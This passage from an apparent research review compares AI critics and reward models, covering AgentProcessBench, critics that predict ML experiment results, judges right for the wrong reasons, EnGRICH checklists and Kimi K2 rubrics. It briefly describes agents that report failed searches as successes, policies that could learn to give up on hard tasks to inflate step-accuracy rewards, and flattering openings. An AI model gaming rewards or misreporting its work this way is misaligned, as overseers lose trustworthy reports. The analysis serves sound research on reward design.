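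Nath and colleagues compared these rules on the same tasks they used to report the result, so the result probably overstates how well the PRM performs. They also found that the highest-scoring step tends to come late in an attempt. Much of the PRM's success may therefore come from recognising a good ending, which is close to what an outcome model does. They did not train a policy on the PRM's scores. Using the highest score as the reward would be risky, because an attempt with one excellent step would score well however many harmful steps it contained.

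A more dependable lesson is that a critic should see what each tool returned. Including the tool's output raised the PRM's accuracy from 55.4% to 60.3%. The output gives the critic a small independent check on the agent's account, because the agent may describe a failed search as a success.

### Current critics on complete agent runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels the steps of complete runs, including the agents' mistakes. Five models each attempted 200 tasks from HotPotQA, GAIA, BFCL and τ²-Bench, producing 1,000 runs and 8,509 steps. Annotators marked each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. The neutral label covers reasonable actions that achieve little, such as a failed attempt to open a valid web page. Once an agent makes an error, every step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

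Two annotators labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Both could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have led them to the same mistakes. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of the steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier, but a modest shared bias would also produce this lower agreement.

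They then prompted 20 models to label the runs, without training them for the task. The table shows seven of them.

| Critic | Steps labelled correctly (%) | First error correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
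| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4 | 42.1 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. About 63% of all steps are correct, based on the published shares of each label, so a critic that approved every step would score about 63%. Eight of the 11 open models score lower than that. On BFCL, where agents call software functions, approving every step would score about 77%, and only three of the 20 critics score higher.

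The strongest open and closed critics both approve too many steps, as the weak critics of olympiad proofs did. They do worst on neutral steps, which they often mark as correct. Fan and colleagues explain that the value of such a step may become clear only later, for instance when the agent uses what it found. The same is true of the museum search.

The labels also show why the share of correct steps would make a bad reward for agents. Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up on hard tasks before it could make more mistakes. A policy trained to raise that share could also learn to give up on hard tasks.

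Step labels helped critics choose among eight attempts at GAIA questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode picked a right answer 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. When it judged each step separately, without carrying errors forward, this fell to 50.9%. The percentages are consistent with 53 questions, in which case the gain would be four questions and the fall seven.

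Training on the human labels helped more. After reinforcement learning on 800 of the runs, a critic labelled 74.6% of the steps in the other 200 correctly, up from 55.3%. Learning from outcomes alone has helped less on these tasks. TIPS added at most 5.4 points to a critic's average first-error score. One of its gains is doubtful because Qwen3-8B-Thinking reached 46.0% after training in Fan and colleagues' experiments, but the untrained model had already scored 46.0% in AgentProcessBench.

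### Judging experiments before anyone runs them

In machine-learning research, an agent can propose a change to a program, train the new version and measure whether it performs better. The measurement is an excellent outside check but can take hours of computing. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict the result from a description of the change. Each proposal is a step in a longer search and is labeled by whether it improved the program, made no difference or made it worse.

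The researchers collected about 28,000 proposals with measured results. They had Gemini-3.1-Pro write critiques, kept those that matched the results, and trained two Qwen-3.5 models on them to act as critics. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the critics for correct predictions. The 9-billion-parameter critic predicted 60.7% of the results correctly and the 35-billion-parameter critic 63.3%, compared with 46.6% for Gemini.

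The test set puts Gemini at a disadvantage, because Gemini got about two thirds of the examples in it wrong in all eight attempts, compared with about 56% of those in the original pool. Reweighting the published scores to match the pool gives Gemini about 51% and the larger critic about 64%, so the critic still has a clear lead.

The form of the critique affected whether training worked. Bai and colleagues gave their critics a fixed list of criteria for each task and required a comparison on every one. With the list, a critic's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 60.7% during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lowered the accuracy of a critic that could reason freely from 54.6% to 40.3%, as its analyses became shorter and more superficial.

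The team next used the critics to reward policies that propose changes. Each policy and its critic started from the same Qwen model but were trained separately. The critic judged every proposal 16 times. If at least 13 judgments agreed, the majority set the reward. Otherwise, the researchers ran the experiment. They had to run 36.3% of proposals, so a limit of 10,000 runs allowed about 110 rounds of training instead of 40.

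The table lists every research area in which, for at least one policy, the critic's rewards did worse than running every proposal. Those shortfalls are in bold, and higher scores are better.

| Area | 9B, all run | 9B, with critic | 35B, all run | 35B, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 12.2 | **12.0** | 12.9 | **12.6** |
| Robotics | 18.8 | **15.9** | 21.2 | 23.5 |
| AI for science | 14.2 | **13.9** | 8.3 | 12.6 |
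| Optimization and theory | 20.0 | **18.1** | 9.8 | 25.1 |
| Classical and adaptive learning | 19.8 | 22.9 | 30.2 | **29.9** |
| Time series | 11.9 | 31.0 | 14.9 | **13.9** |
| Trustworthy learning | 31.1 | 33.2 | 26.7 | **26.5** |
| Average of all 11 areas | 19.6 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Language models are the only area where both policies did worse with the critic, and the differences there are tiny. In each of the other areas with a shortfall, only one policy did worse. Each area contains only one to five tasks, so chance could explain most of these shortfalls. Chance may also have inflated the gains, since two areas (time series and machine-learning systems) account for half of the smaller policy's average improvement.

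The policies trained with the critic also received almost three times as many training rounds. The experiment shows that a fallible reward that is easy to obtain can be more useful than a few measurements that are hard to obtain. It does not show that each of the critic's rewards is as good as a real result. The budget excludes the computation needed for 16 critiques per proposal. Bai and colleagues did train one policy on the critic's verdicts alone, and its scores generally rose over 160 rounds, but they report this for only two selected tasks.

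### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Researchers can't check open-ended writing by experiment, so they usually have a model judge which of two answers is better and compare its choice with a person's. With only two options, the model can easily guess right. Suppose it can tell which answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40. It will get about 80 right, including about 20 by luck. Training that rewards every right verdict also reinforces the reasons the model gave for its lucky guesses. DeepSeek's team had the same problem with a proof critic that gave the right score while citing errors that didn't exist.

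Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens by comparing judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. When the verdict was right, the critique still missed the point 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a judge with 7 billion parameters. In one example about the French Revolution, the judge preferred the right answer for its structure and called both factually correct, although a person had rejected the other for its historical errors.

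These shares may be too high, because a valid criticism can count as a miss if the person did not mention it. Even so, the human critique is a valuable reference. On 49 examples checked by hand, GPT-5-mini correctly classified critiques as sound or unsound 86% of the time when it compared their main points with those of the human critique, and 49% without it.

Wang and colleagues use this comparison as a reward. A wrong verdict earns 0, a right verdict earns 1, and a right verdict with reasons close to the human's earns a bonus. Since few datasets contain human critiques, a second model learns to predict the bonus for those that don't. This second model has to keep learning as the judge changes; when the researchers froze it, its accuracy gradually declined.

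The benefit is smaller than the paper reports. The paper gives the 7-billion-parameter judge an average accuracy of 64.8% on seven tests with the bonus and 61.6% without it. But the seven scores listed for the judge with the bonus average 63.4%, which reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9. That judge was more useful than the verdict-only judge for training a policy. Other models chose the answers of the policy trained on its verdicts in 52% of comparisons, compared with 39% for the policy trained on the verdict-only judge's verdicts.

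### EnGRICH turns human critiques into checklists

A single bonus does not tell the judge which point it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, therefore train a model to write a checklist of the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It first learns from 12,000 pairs with human critiques and then writes checklists for another 48,000 pairs that have only a preferred answer. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

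2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the incorrect point instead, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission. As in the earlier method, only critiques with the right verdict earn this extra reward. When all the judge's attempts at a pair give the wrong verdict, it revises one of them using the marked checklist, without being shown the right verdict.

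On seven tests, a judge based on Gemma3-12B had an average accuracy of 67.4% with verdict rewards alone and 70.3% with the checklists added. A smaller judge based on Qwen3-4B improved from 65.9% to 69.2%. Li and colleagues also ran their own version of Wang and colleagues' method, and it changed the two averages by less than half a point.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the pairs without human critiques. When Li and colleagues used checklists only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques, the Gemma judge's seven scores averaged 67.4%, no better than with verdict rewards alone. The checklist writer also had to keep training. When it stopped training after learning from the human critiques, the average was 66.7%.

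On the 48,000 pairs, however, nothing tests the checklist directly. Its writer earns reward when critiques with right verdicts score higher than critiques with wrong ones. A checklist could do this with points that merely tend to appear with right verdicts, so the original problem may persist in a weaker form. On the pairs with human critiques, the method improved the reasons. The extra reward reduced the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%, as judged by GPT-5.5.

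The best evidence of practical value comes from IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether a model followed its instructions. Training a Qwen3-4B policy with the verdict-only Gemma judge lowered its score from 84.8% to 83.7%, and training with the EnGRICH judge raised it to 87.1%. The judge was a larger model from another family, so this was not self-critique.

### Kimi K2 grades itself against written rubrics

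A model can also judge its own open-ended answers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that writes several answers to a request, then acts as critic and compares them in pairs using written rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity and relevance, some forbid tricks such as opening with praise for the user, and people write others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot keeps training the critic on tasks with checkable results, hoping this will also improve its judgment on other tasks.

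The method ranks whole answers and produces no step labels. Moonshot published no comparison with a version of the model trained without the method, so its contribution to performance is unknown. Moonshot's report acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. Rubrics also do not guarantee impartiality, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even in yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria.

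### Features that matter more than the subject

Self-critique tends to work when outcomes can be checked against something other than a model's opinion, at least for a sample of cases. This predicts success better than whether the task is mathematical. Most critics handled Olympiad proofs badly, but fairly small critics learned to predict the results of machine-learning proposals, where measured results were available as a check. Similarly, the questions about sound recordings in AudioRSI had known answers.

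The outcome also has to depend closely on the steps. This dependence is weaker in agent work, which helps explain why TIPS gained less there than in mathematics. It also helps if guesses are unlikely to be right. Guessing rarely produces the correct numerical answer, but it often picks the better of two essays, which is why judges of essays benefit from human critiques as well as human verdicts. Finally, people must be able to agree on a step's label without knowing what happened next. By these standards, fixing a program with thorough tests is closer to grade-school arithmetic than an olympiad proof is, and the steps of the museum search are hard to label even though the question is trivial.
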